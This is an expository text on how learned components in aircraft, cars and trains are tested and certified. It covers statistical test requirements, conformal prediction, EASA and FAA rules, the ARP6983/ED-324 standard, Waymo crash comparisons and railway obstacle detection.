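Successive images from one camera are correlated in the same way. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies a proposed emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system warns the pilots if the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. Pai considers only the warning, which backs up pilots who are already watching for signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure. The allowable probability of missing a sign is 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

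The system must detect the sign from at most 85 m away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the aircraft covers 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network processes 12 images, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so the system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

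If the network misses each image independently with probability q, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. At q = 0.1 this gives about 5 in 100,000, well within the target. The highest acceptable value of q is about 0.124, so Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses one image in ten could thus be good enough.

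But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light, and the network has no memory, so similar images tend to produce the same mistake. If the 12 images always succeeded or failed together, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. In a less extreme case, low sun might make the network miss every image on 1% of approaches and about 9% of images on the rest. Its average miss rate would still be 10%, but the system would fail on at least 1% of approaches, 50 times the target.

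Pai accepts that the images are not independent and says that engineers may use the formula to set requirements but must test with realistic sequences to verify them. These tests are needed because a network can meet the requirement for single images while the system misses its own target by a wide margin. By the 3/p rule, showing directly that the system meets its target would take 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. That is a lot of testing, but it is possible, unlike three billion hours.

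Pai also calculates that a test of the single-image requirement needs at least 26,393 independent images to keep the probability of an error above 1.2 percentage points to one in a thousand. Twelve images from one approach do not count as 12 independent samples. The calculations leave out false alarms, which Pai plans to add.

### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can run faster than real time and on many computers at once. With 1,000 computers each running 1,000 times faster than real time, simulating three billion hours of flight would take 125 days. But this would measure the failure rate of the simulated aircraft, which would match the real aircraft's only if the simulator reproduced the causes of rare failures and how often they occur.

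*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose each flight meets one gust, whose strength x follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The aircraft fails if x exceeds 5, which happens on about one flight in 3.5 million. The engineer instead draws gusts from a distribution centred on 5, so about half the runs fail. Each failure then counts as

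w = (real probability density of x) / (density used in the simulation) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

A failure at x = 5 counts as 0.0000037 of a failure. Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of runs gives an estimate of the true failure probability. With 10,000 runs, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 2.4%. Ordinary simulation would need about six billion runs for the same precision.

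That 2.4% does not include errors in the simulator. If real gusts are 10% stronger than the simulated ones, the true failure probability is nearly ten times the estimate. Importance sampling can also miss a type of failure. If downward gusts below −5 were just as dangerous, a simulation centred on +5 would almost never produce them. The estimate would then be half the true value, and the results would not show the error.

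*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures instead of estimating their rate. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances at each step of a simulated flight, such as gusts, sensor noise or another pilot's turns. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for choosing unlikely disturbances, so over many runs it learns to produce plausible sequences that end in a failure. Engineers can then repair the system or decide that the sequence is too improbable to matter. If the search finds nothing, failures may still exist, because the search may have missed them or the simulator may be unable to represent them. Bak and Tran also searched for failures, working backwards from collisions, and found some that millions of random encounters had missed.

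### Conformal prediction

Some applications need a limit on a model's error rather than a failure rate. For example, a manufacturer may want to know how far a surrogate's predicted wing load could be from the simulation. *Conformal prediction* provides a range without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. To cover 90% of new cases, an engineer takes these steps:

1. Collect 99 cases that the surrogate did not see in training, and calculate its error on each, ignoring the sign.
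2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Select error number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, rounding up if necessary.
4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it to get the range.

If the 90th smallest error is 4 kN and the surrogate predicts 100 kN, the range is 96 to 104 kN. The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest.

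The 90% figure is an average over many possible calibration sets and new cases, and is not guaranteed for each kind of case. If a tenth of the cases are close to a stall, the ranges could contain every true value elsewhere and none near the stall, and still average 90%.

Conformal prediction also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for the one calibration set an engineer has. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) show that with 100 calibration cases, about 46% of calibration sets give ranges that cover less than 90% of new cases, and about 10% give ranges that cover less than 86%. Small calibration sets are common in aircraft design because an engineer may want a separate range for each part of a wing and have only a few computationally demanding simulations for each.

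Their remedy, published in December 2025, is to set the range with a larger error. The engineer chooses a minimum coverage and how confident to be of reaching it, such as 90% coverage with 95% confidence. If the m-th smallest of N errors sets the range, its true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters m and N − m + 1. The engineer picks the smallest m that gives at least a 95% probability that coverage exceeds 90%. With 99 errors, that means the 95th smallest instead of the 90th. This makes the ranges wider. If they become too wide to be useful, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting lower coverage or confidence. With very large calibration sets, the two methods give almost the same range.

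The basic limit on testing still applies. With 29 calibration errors, this rule has to select the largest, and with fewer it cannot give a finite range. The 3/p rule gives nearly the same minimum, 3/0.1 = 30. Covering all but one case in a million would take about three million calibration errors.

Both methods also assume that operating data resemble the calibration data. Suppose a runway network's daytime errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m. The 90% range is then about 0.9 m either side of the estimate. If the errors double at night, the same range covers only 45% of cases, and a larger daytime calibration set would not help. Ninety-nine successive images from one landing are also a poor calibration set, because they represent only that landing.

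### Building an operational design domain from data

Test results therefore need a description of the conditions they cover. Experts usually write the operational design domain by hand, but they may struggle to specify which combinations of many variables belong in it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the domain from recorded operating conditions.

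Their method centres a smooth bump on each recorded state, with a height of 1 that falls towards zero with distance. The bumps are wider where records are close together and narrower around isolated ones. To score a new state, software combines the heights of all the bumps there:

score = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N).

Two bumps with heights of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold calculated by conformal prediction from records held back for this purpose. If engineers know that some states lie outside the domain, the software narrows the nearby bumps until those states score below a chosen limit.

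The researchers tested the method on simplified versions of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, for which they knew the true domain. They used 622,110 recorded states for vertical advice and 385,925 for horizontal advice, then checked a million new points for each. Over 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points inside the true vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one.

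These figures are consistent with the threshold, which was set to exclude at most 10% of valid states, because that limit applies only to new states that resemble the recorded ones. Many of the test points lay in parts of the domain where no states had been recorded, so the conformal guarantee did not cover them. Rejecting these points is cautious, but a monitor based on this domain would raise many false alarms if the aircraft began to operate there.

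A simpler approach is to draw a *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. The hull can include large regions with no data. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical domain, the hull accepted 55% of test points there, while their method accepted 4%. Adding known examples from the forbidden region cut the 4% to about 0.6%.

In a real application, nobody knows the true domain, so engineers need another way to estimate how much the data leave out. They can divide the conditions into cells, such as ranges of speed, height and visibility, and count the cells that contain exactly one record. If 100 of 10,000 independent records are alone in their cells, there is roughly a 1% chance that the next record will fall in a cell with no data. This estimate depends on the size of the cells and on whether the records include the variable that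 matters.

A domain built this way describes the conditions a system has operated in, which are not always safe. Christensen and colleagues warn that unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the domain unless someone marks them as forbidden. If pilots had often landed with a tailwind above the permitted limit, the method would count those landings as normal. The researchers did not test how the method performs when operating conditions change after data collection or when records are labelled wrongly.

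## Certifying learned components in aviation

Before a component can fly on a passenger aircraft, its maker has to convince a regulator that there is enough evidence for it. Regulators and manufacturers agreed long ago on what evidence conventional software needs, but they have not agreed on it for learned components. In October 2026, Europe's detailed rules were still proposals, the joint industry standard was a draft, and the best-documented American case was an advisory tool at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect.

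### How regulators approve conventional software

Approval begins with the aircraft and works down to the code. Under ARP4754B, an SAE International standard, engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what happens if each one fails, and assign development assurance levels. They then divide each system's requirements among hardware and software items. Under DO-178C, the standard for software, engineers refine each software item's requirements until a programmer can write code directly from them, and they record which code and tests belong to each requirement.

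Tests based on requirements can all pass even if some of the code never runs. Engineers measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests exercise. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the rule "pull up if the spare height is negative and the landing gear is up", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. If some code still has not run, the engineers have missed a test or a requirement, or the code does something that no requirement calls for.

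### Where the process fails for a network

Much of this still works for a neural network. The program that runs it is short, conventional code that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, and engineers can trace and test that code as usual. But the network's behaviour depends on its coefficients. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned joint standard, a machine develops the network's detailed design, and nobody can trace that design directly to the function's requirements. The table compares the affected steps, based on the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues.

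| Step | Conventional software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed requirements | Engineers write them until the code follows directly | Training data largely take their place |
| Tracing | Each piece of code leads back to a requirement | No single coefficient implements a requirement |
| Structural coverage | Unexecuted code exposes missing tests or unwanted functions | A single test can execute everything |
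| Installation on board | Engineers compile the code they reviewed | Engineers convert a network trained with different hardware and software |

Code coverage is a poor test of a neural network because the code repeats the same few statements for every neuron. One image normally makes some neurons positive and others negative, so it executes every statement and both outcomes of the only decision, max(0, z). A network with random coefficients would reach 100% coverage just as easily. Coverage is still some evidence about the code that runs the network, but not about whether the network can find a runway.

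### EASA's learning assurance

EASA fills this gap with *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements, cope with new inputs (*generalisation*) and tolerate small disturbances (*robustness*). Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. In outline, the developer has to do six things:

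1. Define the component's task, operating conditions and required performance.
2. Specify the data and check that they are complete, correctly labelled and representative of those conditions.
3. Train the network and record the data, settings and software, so that an auditor can trace how each version came about.
4. Verify the trained network on separate data, including its generalisation and robustness.
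5. Convert the network for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. Verify the converted network on that computer and within the whole system.

One of EASA's objectives for the fourth step asks for a numerical limit on generalisation, meaning how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on the data already seen. Theory provides such limits, but simple ones are useless for networks. For example, suppose a network has k bits of coefficients and n independent training examples. With 95% confidence, its true error rate exceeds its error rate in training by at most

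√((k ln 2 + 3) / (2n)).

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 coefficients. At 32 bits each, k, the total number of bits, is 416,000, and keeping the gap below one percentage point would take 1.4 billion examples. If the developer instead fixes the coefficients and tests the network on fresh data, the term with k disappears and 15,000 examples are enough. Sharper theoretical limits exist, but this difference explains why separate test data matter so much. EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to find practical ways to meet the learning assurance objectives.

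The fifth step matters because engineers often shrink a network to fit a flight computer. If they store coefficients between −1 and 1 in 8 bits instead of 32, the stored values are about 0.008 apart and each coefficient can be wrong by up to 0.004. In a neuron with 100 inputs of size 1, these errors could add up to 0.4. The developer therefore has to test the converted network as well as the original.

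### Explanations, mitigation and levels of AI

EASA also requires *explainability*. Engineers and auditors need enough information to find the cause of an error, and pilots need to understand an output well enough to use it. A heat map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result. It can reveal that a network relies on a shadow instead of the runway markings, but it cannot show that the estimated position is correct. Explanations may even do harm. In a study Tan cites, they led people to accept AI recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right.

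When developers cannot fully explain a network, EASA expects other safety measures to reduce the remaining risk, and run-time monitors are an obvious candidate. This concession is sensible, but some of the evidence for safety must then come from the monitor instead of the network.

The amount of evidence required depends partly on who makes the decisions. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI. Level 0 processes information without taking part in decisions, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 decides or acts under human oversight, and Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from development assurance levels, which depend on how severe a failure could be. A Level 1 system could still need assurance level A if the crew had no other way to detect a wrong recommendation. EASA warns that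 putting a human in the loop is not enough.

For now, EASA accepts only components trained on labelled examples before installation, and none at assurance level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that being a small part of a larger system does not by itself lower a network's assurance level.

### Europe's proposed rules

Most of this guidance comes from a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024 and describes as not yet definitive. EASA applies such guidance to real projects through a *special condition*, a requirement for technology that the ordinary rules do not cover. One such condition, EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires an applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the concept paper current at the time.

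EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers AI Levels 1 and 2. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal applies to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train InnoCube's controller.

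The proposal exists because of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. Most of these requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that future aviation rules on AI have to take them into account. EASA says the proposal is meant to do this for the aviation domains named in Article 108, and to provide a framework that it can later extend to others.

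The public consultation was due to end in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, but it closed in March. The same article lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the members of the group that helped to draft the text. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September, so it is unclear which parts industry contested. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

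EASA's guidance has meanwhile advanced further than its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of a new concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems. The comment period closed on 12 August.

### The joint standard

Aircraft makers sell worldwide, so they want one standard that every authority accepts, as with DO-178C. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) describes the shortcomings of existing methods. Its planned standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to fill the gap between ARP4754B and DO-178C.

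The draft introduces the *machine learning constituent*, a unit of one or more trained models and the data processing they need. For a landing camera, this could include the network and the software that crops and brightens each image. Engineers first write requirements for the constituent, then prepare the data, design and train the model, and verify the result. They then implement it as ordinary software and hardware under the existing standards.

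The draft calls for engineers to compare the trained model with the implemented one at the level of the whole system or software architecture, once the parts are back together. Checking each part separately can miss errors in how they connect. For example, if a graphics processor runs most of a network and the main processor runs the last layer, each program may match its own specification while the two use a different order for the numbers passed between them.

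The committee treats an installed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and defines correctness by performance thresholds. A network that misses one sign in ten could therefore be correct if its requirement allows that error rate. This approach therefore depends on choosing the right threshold for the system, which is not obvious when successive errors are correlated.

The first edition will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately. SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot, which ended in April 2025, and aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A report on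 reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

### The American route

The FAA has started with individual applications instead of general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, it says developers should use existing methods wherever they work, begin with low-risk functions and keep people accountable for what AI does. New methods come in through *issue papers*, in which the FAA and an applicant agree on how the applicant will show that an unusual design meets the rules.

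Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a case at Collins Aerospace, which wanted a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is at level D. The case is also favourable because the conventional algorithm can presumably provide the right answer for any test input, whereas no such algorithm exists for finding a runway in an image.

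The FAA also thinks the joint standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for the network's precision, expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes, for its behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, and for how completely the data cover those conditions. The applicant then has to show that the installed system meets these requirements.

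The FAA's latest research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, appeared in June 2026 but covers work from 2021 to 2024. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, which goes further than the roadmap's preference for existing methods. It also examines run-time assurance and contingency management (planning how an aircraft should respond when something goes wrong).

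A manufacturer that has to satisfy both the FAA and EASA could have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost would keep learned components out of aircraft altogether. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, so they have an interest in a single process, but their concern is reasonable. In June 2026 the two agencies agreed that their leaders would regularly review approval routes for new technology (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

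### A landing aid from function to evidence

A camera-based landing aid shows how these requirements fit together. Daedalean, a developer of such systems, produced two reports with EASA on adapting conventional assurance to neural networks, and EASA's concept paper uses a visual landing system as an example. AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) describes the second study, which took ten months. The FAA then flight-tested the landing system with Daedalean, partly to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA too, and published a report in 2022. These are research studies, not an application for approval, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

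The first step is to define the function and its worst failure. Suppose the aid shows the runway's position to an airline pilot, who must still see the runway before landing. An undetected error could significantly reduce the safety margin, which makes it a major failure and puts the aid at level C. If the same network steered an automatic landing in fog, an error could kill everyone on board. The aid would then need level A, which EASA does not yet accept for a learned component.

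Next, the engineers turn the system's requirement into one for the network. Suppose the aid has to locate the runway's corners to within 6 m from 3,000 m away. If the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, one pixel covers 3,000/2,000 = 1.5 m at that distance, so the network may be wrong by up to 4 pixels. The test data's labels must be more accurate than that, perhaps to within one pixel, or the engineers can't tell a good estimate from a bad one.

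The data also have to cover the operating conditions. Six distances, five sideways offsets, four types of lighting and four types of weather give 480 combinations. With 30 approaches for each, the developer needs 14,400 approaches. If the developer shuffles all the images and sets a tenth aside for testing, most test images will have a near-duplicate from the same approach in the training data, and the score will mostly measure memorization. Testing on runways that are not in the training data avoids this.

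The developer then trains the network, fixes its coefficients, converts it for the aircraft's computer and repeats the tests there. A monitor checks the corners against the runway's surveyed shape and the computed position against satellite navigation. The monitor needs its own tests, particularly for conditions such as low cloud that could affect the camera when the crew relies on the aid most.

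The evidence for approval would include the safety assessment, the operating conditions, the checks on the data, the training records, both sets of network tests and the tests of the monitor. EASA also asks how the operator will detect falling performance in service. For example, a new type of runway light could make images differ from the training data without any change to the aircraft.

### What regulators have approved

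The strongest public case is the Collins altitude adviser at level D. The FAA's approved issue paper, project SP06883WI-Q, covers several equipment standards. It establishes how Collins can show compliance but does not by itself authorize installation of the equipment. The public account of the issue paper comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins.

In Europe, approvals have come more slowly than expected. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway overrun alerting as a likely first application, followed by traffic detection. The head of EASA's AI programme said a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. But EASA's conference paper in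 September 2026 named no approved learned component and described AI that assists aircrew as something "being explored".

EASA approved an overrun alerting system for Embraer's E2 airliner in 2026. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) says that the system uses "predictive algorithms", but these could just as well be conventional equations for braking and deceleration, so the approval does not show that EASA has approved a learned component. The X-62A and InnoCube flights do not show this either, since they were experiments without passengers.

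### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects data checks, network tests and proofs to support a claim about the system that they can't establish on their own. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly, and they explain why the smaller claims together are enough.

For the landing aid, the main claim could be that a dangerous, undetected error occurs less than once in 100,000 flight hours under the stated conditions. This would follow if:

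- the network rarely makes a dangerous error under those conditions;
- the monitor catches most of these errors;
- few causes affect both the network and the monitor;
- the installed network behaves like the tested one;
- the crew uses the aid only under the stated conditions.

Writing the argument out exposes gaps that can go unnoticed in a folder of test reports. For example, excellent results for the network and the monitor don't show whether both could fail from the same cause. Writing it out also shows how doubts accumulate. If engineers are 95% confident in each of the five claims, the doubts can add up to 25%, leaving 75% confidence that all five are true.

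Tan describes several methods for building such arguments. AMLAS builds a safety case for a machine learning component in stages, while Assurance 2.0 is meant to make the connection between claims and evidence more rigorous. No method can ensure that the argument is right. The people who write it usually want approval, so they may look harder for support than for objections. An independent reviewer should therefore look for flaws in each step.

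*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) uses an assurance case to apply MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria, to a neural controller. The criteria rest on an implicit assumption that engineers can verify a controller directly. The researchers placed a safety filter based on control barrier functions after the network. Engineers can then conclude that the aircraft is safe without fully verifying the controller, using a simpler set of facts about the controller, the filter and the aircraft.

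They examined the sections on system safety and computer systems and found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet in the usual way. One requires an evaluation of software to eliminate hazardous events, and the other a plan to verify all the system's functions. They found no limitation on using the argument for the second criterion, but for the first it works only for hazards that the filter prevents. If the filter enforces a minimum height, for instance, the argument cannot show that the network will not waste fuel until the engines stop.

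The argument also requires detailed evidence about the filter. Engineers have to review each safety limit, check the aircraft model against a more detailed simulation, justify the assumed disturbances, and measure how closely the aircraft follows commands, which was the item that mattered on the X-62A. Rowanhill and colleagues worked with an abstract design instead of a particular aircraft, so they have shown how an application could be structured but not that a military authority would accept it.

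### What should carry the weight at level A

The committee behind the joint standard has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The disagreement is partly about which kind of evidence matters most.

DO-178C, which supporters of process evidence can cite, has decades of experience behind it, while learning assurance has almost none. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a method with no past successes a one-in-two chance of meeting its target. This figure reflects ignorance and isn't a prediction, but it shows how little a new process can contribute at first.

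The FAA prefers evidence about the finished product, which avoids this difficulty, but testing can provide only limited evidence at the levels where the dispute matters. An FAA-sponsored initiative has proposed three *Overarching Properties* as another way to judge a product. *Intent* means that the developers have correctly described what the product should do, *correctness* means that it does this, and *innocuity* means that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity is especially hard to show for a network, because engineers cannot separate the coefficients that perform the intended function from those that do something else.

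Others would rely on system architecture. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose work Tan discusses, argue that where engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, a strongly assured guard or a different kind of secondary system should compensate. ASTM F3269 takes this approach, and ARP4754 already has a similar rule. If two independent items would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, one can be at level A and the other as low as level C. In principle, a network at level C could therefore contribute to the most critical functions, but the two items must actually be independent, and the level A item must be able to keep the aircraft safe alone.

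Formal proof gives the strongest evidence where engineers can write down the required property and the network is small enough. Collision avoidance networks meet both conditions, but a large network that finds runways in camera images meets neither. Where the proof fails for a collision avoidance network, a safety net can replace the network's outputs.

No single kind of evidence suits every component. For a learned controller, evidence from the system's architecture looks most promising, because a simple filter can check the controller's commands against the laws of motion. Perception is harder, because a guard that could find the runway with level A assurance would often make the network unnecessary. The case for a perception network therefore has to rest on several independent sensors. EASA's refusal to accept levels A and B for now is reasonable given this evidence.

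### Components that learn in service

A network that keeps learning after installation is even harder to certify, because the regulator would be approving coefficients that do not yet exist. EASA and the joint standard exclude such components for now, and the FAA's first approvals will cover only fixed ones. A developer can still use reinforcement learning in a simulator and then fix the network before installation, as the InnoCube team did.

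Rowanhill and colleagues argue that run-time assurance could make it possible to certify even a controller that learns in operation, because the filter does not depend on how the controller chooses its commands. This is correct for the hazards the filter covers, but the argument doesn't limit how often the filter has to act. If later learning made the controller trigger a backup a hundred times as often, the backup would also fail a hundred times as often, even though neither it nor the filter had changed. A regulator would need a limit on the activation rate and a rule for switching off learning or the controller when the rate rises.

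Developers can avoid most of this by collecting data in service and retraining the network on the ground. Each version then has fixed coefficients, so engineers can test it and a regulator can review it before any aircraft receives it. This slows improvements, and the developer has to repeat much of the verification for every version.

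## Assurance rules for cars, railways and nuclear plants

An airliner cannot stop in midair, so anything it depends on has to work until it lands. A train can stop where it is, and a car usually can. A reactor can shut down but still needs cooling. These differences, along with how much operating data each industry collects and who must approve a design, explain why learned components already drive taxis but have barely entered the safety systems of railways and nuclear plants.

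### Four car standards and one pedestrian

Suppose a driverless car travels at 20 m/s on an unlit road at night, and a pedestrian in dark clothing is crossing ahead. The car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs about 39 m to stop. Its camera network detects the pedestrian at 30 m, so the car hits them at about 11 m/s.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a broken camera or a program bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still avoid the harm. Together the ratings set a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Hitting a pedestrian at speed gets the worst rating for severity and, with nobody at the wheel, the worst for controllability too. The hazard is then at level D if the car spends more than 10% of its time in such conditions,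 and at C if it spends between 1% and 10%. But ISO 26262 is little help with this accident, because the camera, the computer and the program all worked as designed and the fault was that the network wasn't good enough in the dark.

ISO 21448 covers accidents like this, where nothing has failed. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, here darkness and dark clothing together, and either improve the system or restrict its use. They could add a thermal camera, or limit the car to 17 m/s on unlit roads, where it would stop in about 29 m. They also have to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet, which is much harder.

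In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The safety driver wasn't watching the road.

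ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components and their data. In the pedestrian example, the developer might require the network to detect people in dark clothing from 40 m, then check whether the data are sufficient to test this. If 1% of 100,000 test images were taken at night, and 5% of those show a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road, the developer has only 50 relevant images. By the 3/p rule, even a perfect score on 50 independent images shows only that the network misses fewer than about 6% of such pedestrians.

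UL 4600 applies to the whole driverless vehicle and requires an assurance case. It lists topics that the case must address instead of setting a driving test, and it requires an independent assessment. The developer must also choose measurements that would show if the case's argument is wrong. If the case assumes that the car detects a pedestrian too late at most once per million kilometres, and the fleet does so three times per million, the argument has failed even if nobody has been hurt.

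None of these standards is a federal requirement in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety rules. The road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate and order a recall afterwards, and some states, such as California, require permits for driverless fleets. European authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The American system lets a company put learned components on the road sooner, so more of the evidence comes from the road itself. (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the distance rule discussed earlier, could be part of that evidence, but it does not help a car that fails to see the pedestrian.)

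### A driverless fleet's crash record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared the fleet's crashes up to the end of January 2025 with human drivers' crashes in the same areas, on similar types of road and in similar vehicles. The Waymo crash data came from reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

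Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, though that estimate is based on only a handful of Waymo crashes. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

This is strong evidence about injury crashes but much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers have enough injury crashes that a difference can show up within tens of millions of miles. Deaths are rarer. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than theirs.

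The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The human comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo's cars are better than a careful driver in a new car. The fleet's software also changed during the period. An average over all hours could hide a weakness at night, as it did for the runway network. The record does not transfer to another company's cars, which may have different sensors and operate in different places.

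### Railway interlocking

A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.8 m/s² needs more than 1.2 km to stop, because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. The driver often can't see that far, so railways cannot rely on sight to keep trains apart. They use *interlocking*, a set of rules that prevents a signal from clearing until the route behind it is safe. In simplified form, a signal may turn green only if

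- every movable section of track on the route is locked in the right position;
- no other train is on the route;
- no conflicting route is in use.

Nineteenth-century signal boxes enforced these rules with metal bars that blocked the wrong levers. Modern interlockings use relays or computers, and the rules are short enough to prove correct. As in the proof for the descending aircraft, engineers show that the condition holds at the start, when no two trains have permission to enter the same section, and that no permitted change to a signal or route can break it.

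The equipment also fails safe. In a *track circuit*, a current flows through the rails and holds a relay up. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A power cut or a broken wire has the same effect, and a broken rail usually does too. This design works only because stopping is safe for a train. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its controls must keep working when a wire breaks.

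Interlocking is an old form of run-time assurance. A dispatcher, a timetable program or a neural network can request any route, and the interlocking blocks the unsafe ones. But it monitors only trains and track equipment, so the driver has to watch for hazards such as a fallen tree or a person on the line. Many driverless metros avoid this problem with fences and platform doors, but fencing in a whole national network would cost far too much.

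### Learned obstacle detection on trains

Starting in 2022, the German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens Mobility, studied how to approve obstacle detection based on machine learning for driverless regional trains. It aimed to establish what evidence an approval would need and did not apply to put a particular train into service.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2024) studied the same function for a driverless freight train in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They argue that such a train could already be certified if developers applied ISO 21448 and UL 4600 alongside the railway standards. They also calculate that several detectors together could meet the target for safety integrity level 3, the second-highest railway level, which allows less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. This result has not been measured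 in service, and it depends on how often fog or darkness makes several detectors fail at once.

The task is harder for a train than for a car because of the distances involved. If a train's camera had the same 2,000-pixel focal length as the landing aid, a person half a metre wide would appear less than one pixel wide at 1.2 km. At 40 km/h the train needs only 77 m to stop, and at that distance the person would appear 13 pixels wide. Slow movements in depots and sidings are therefore a more realistic first use than fast main lines.

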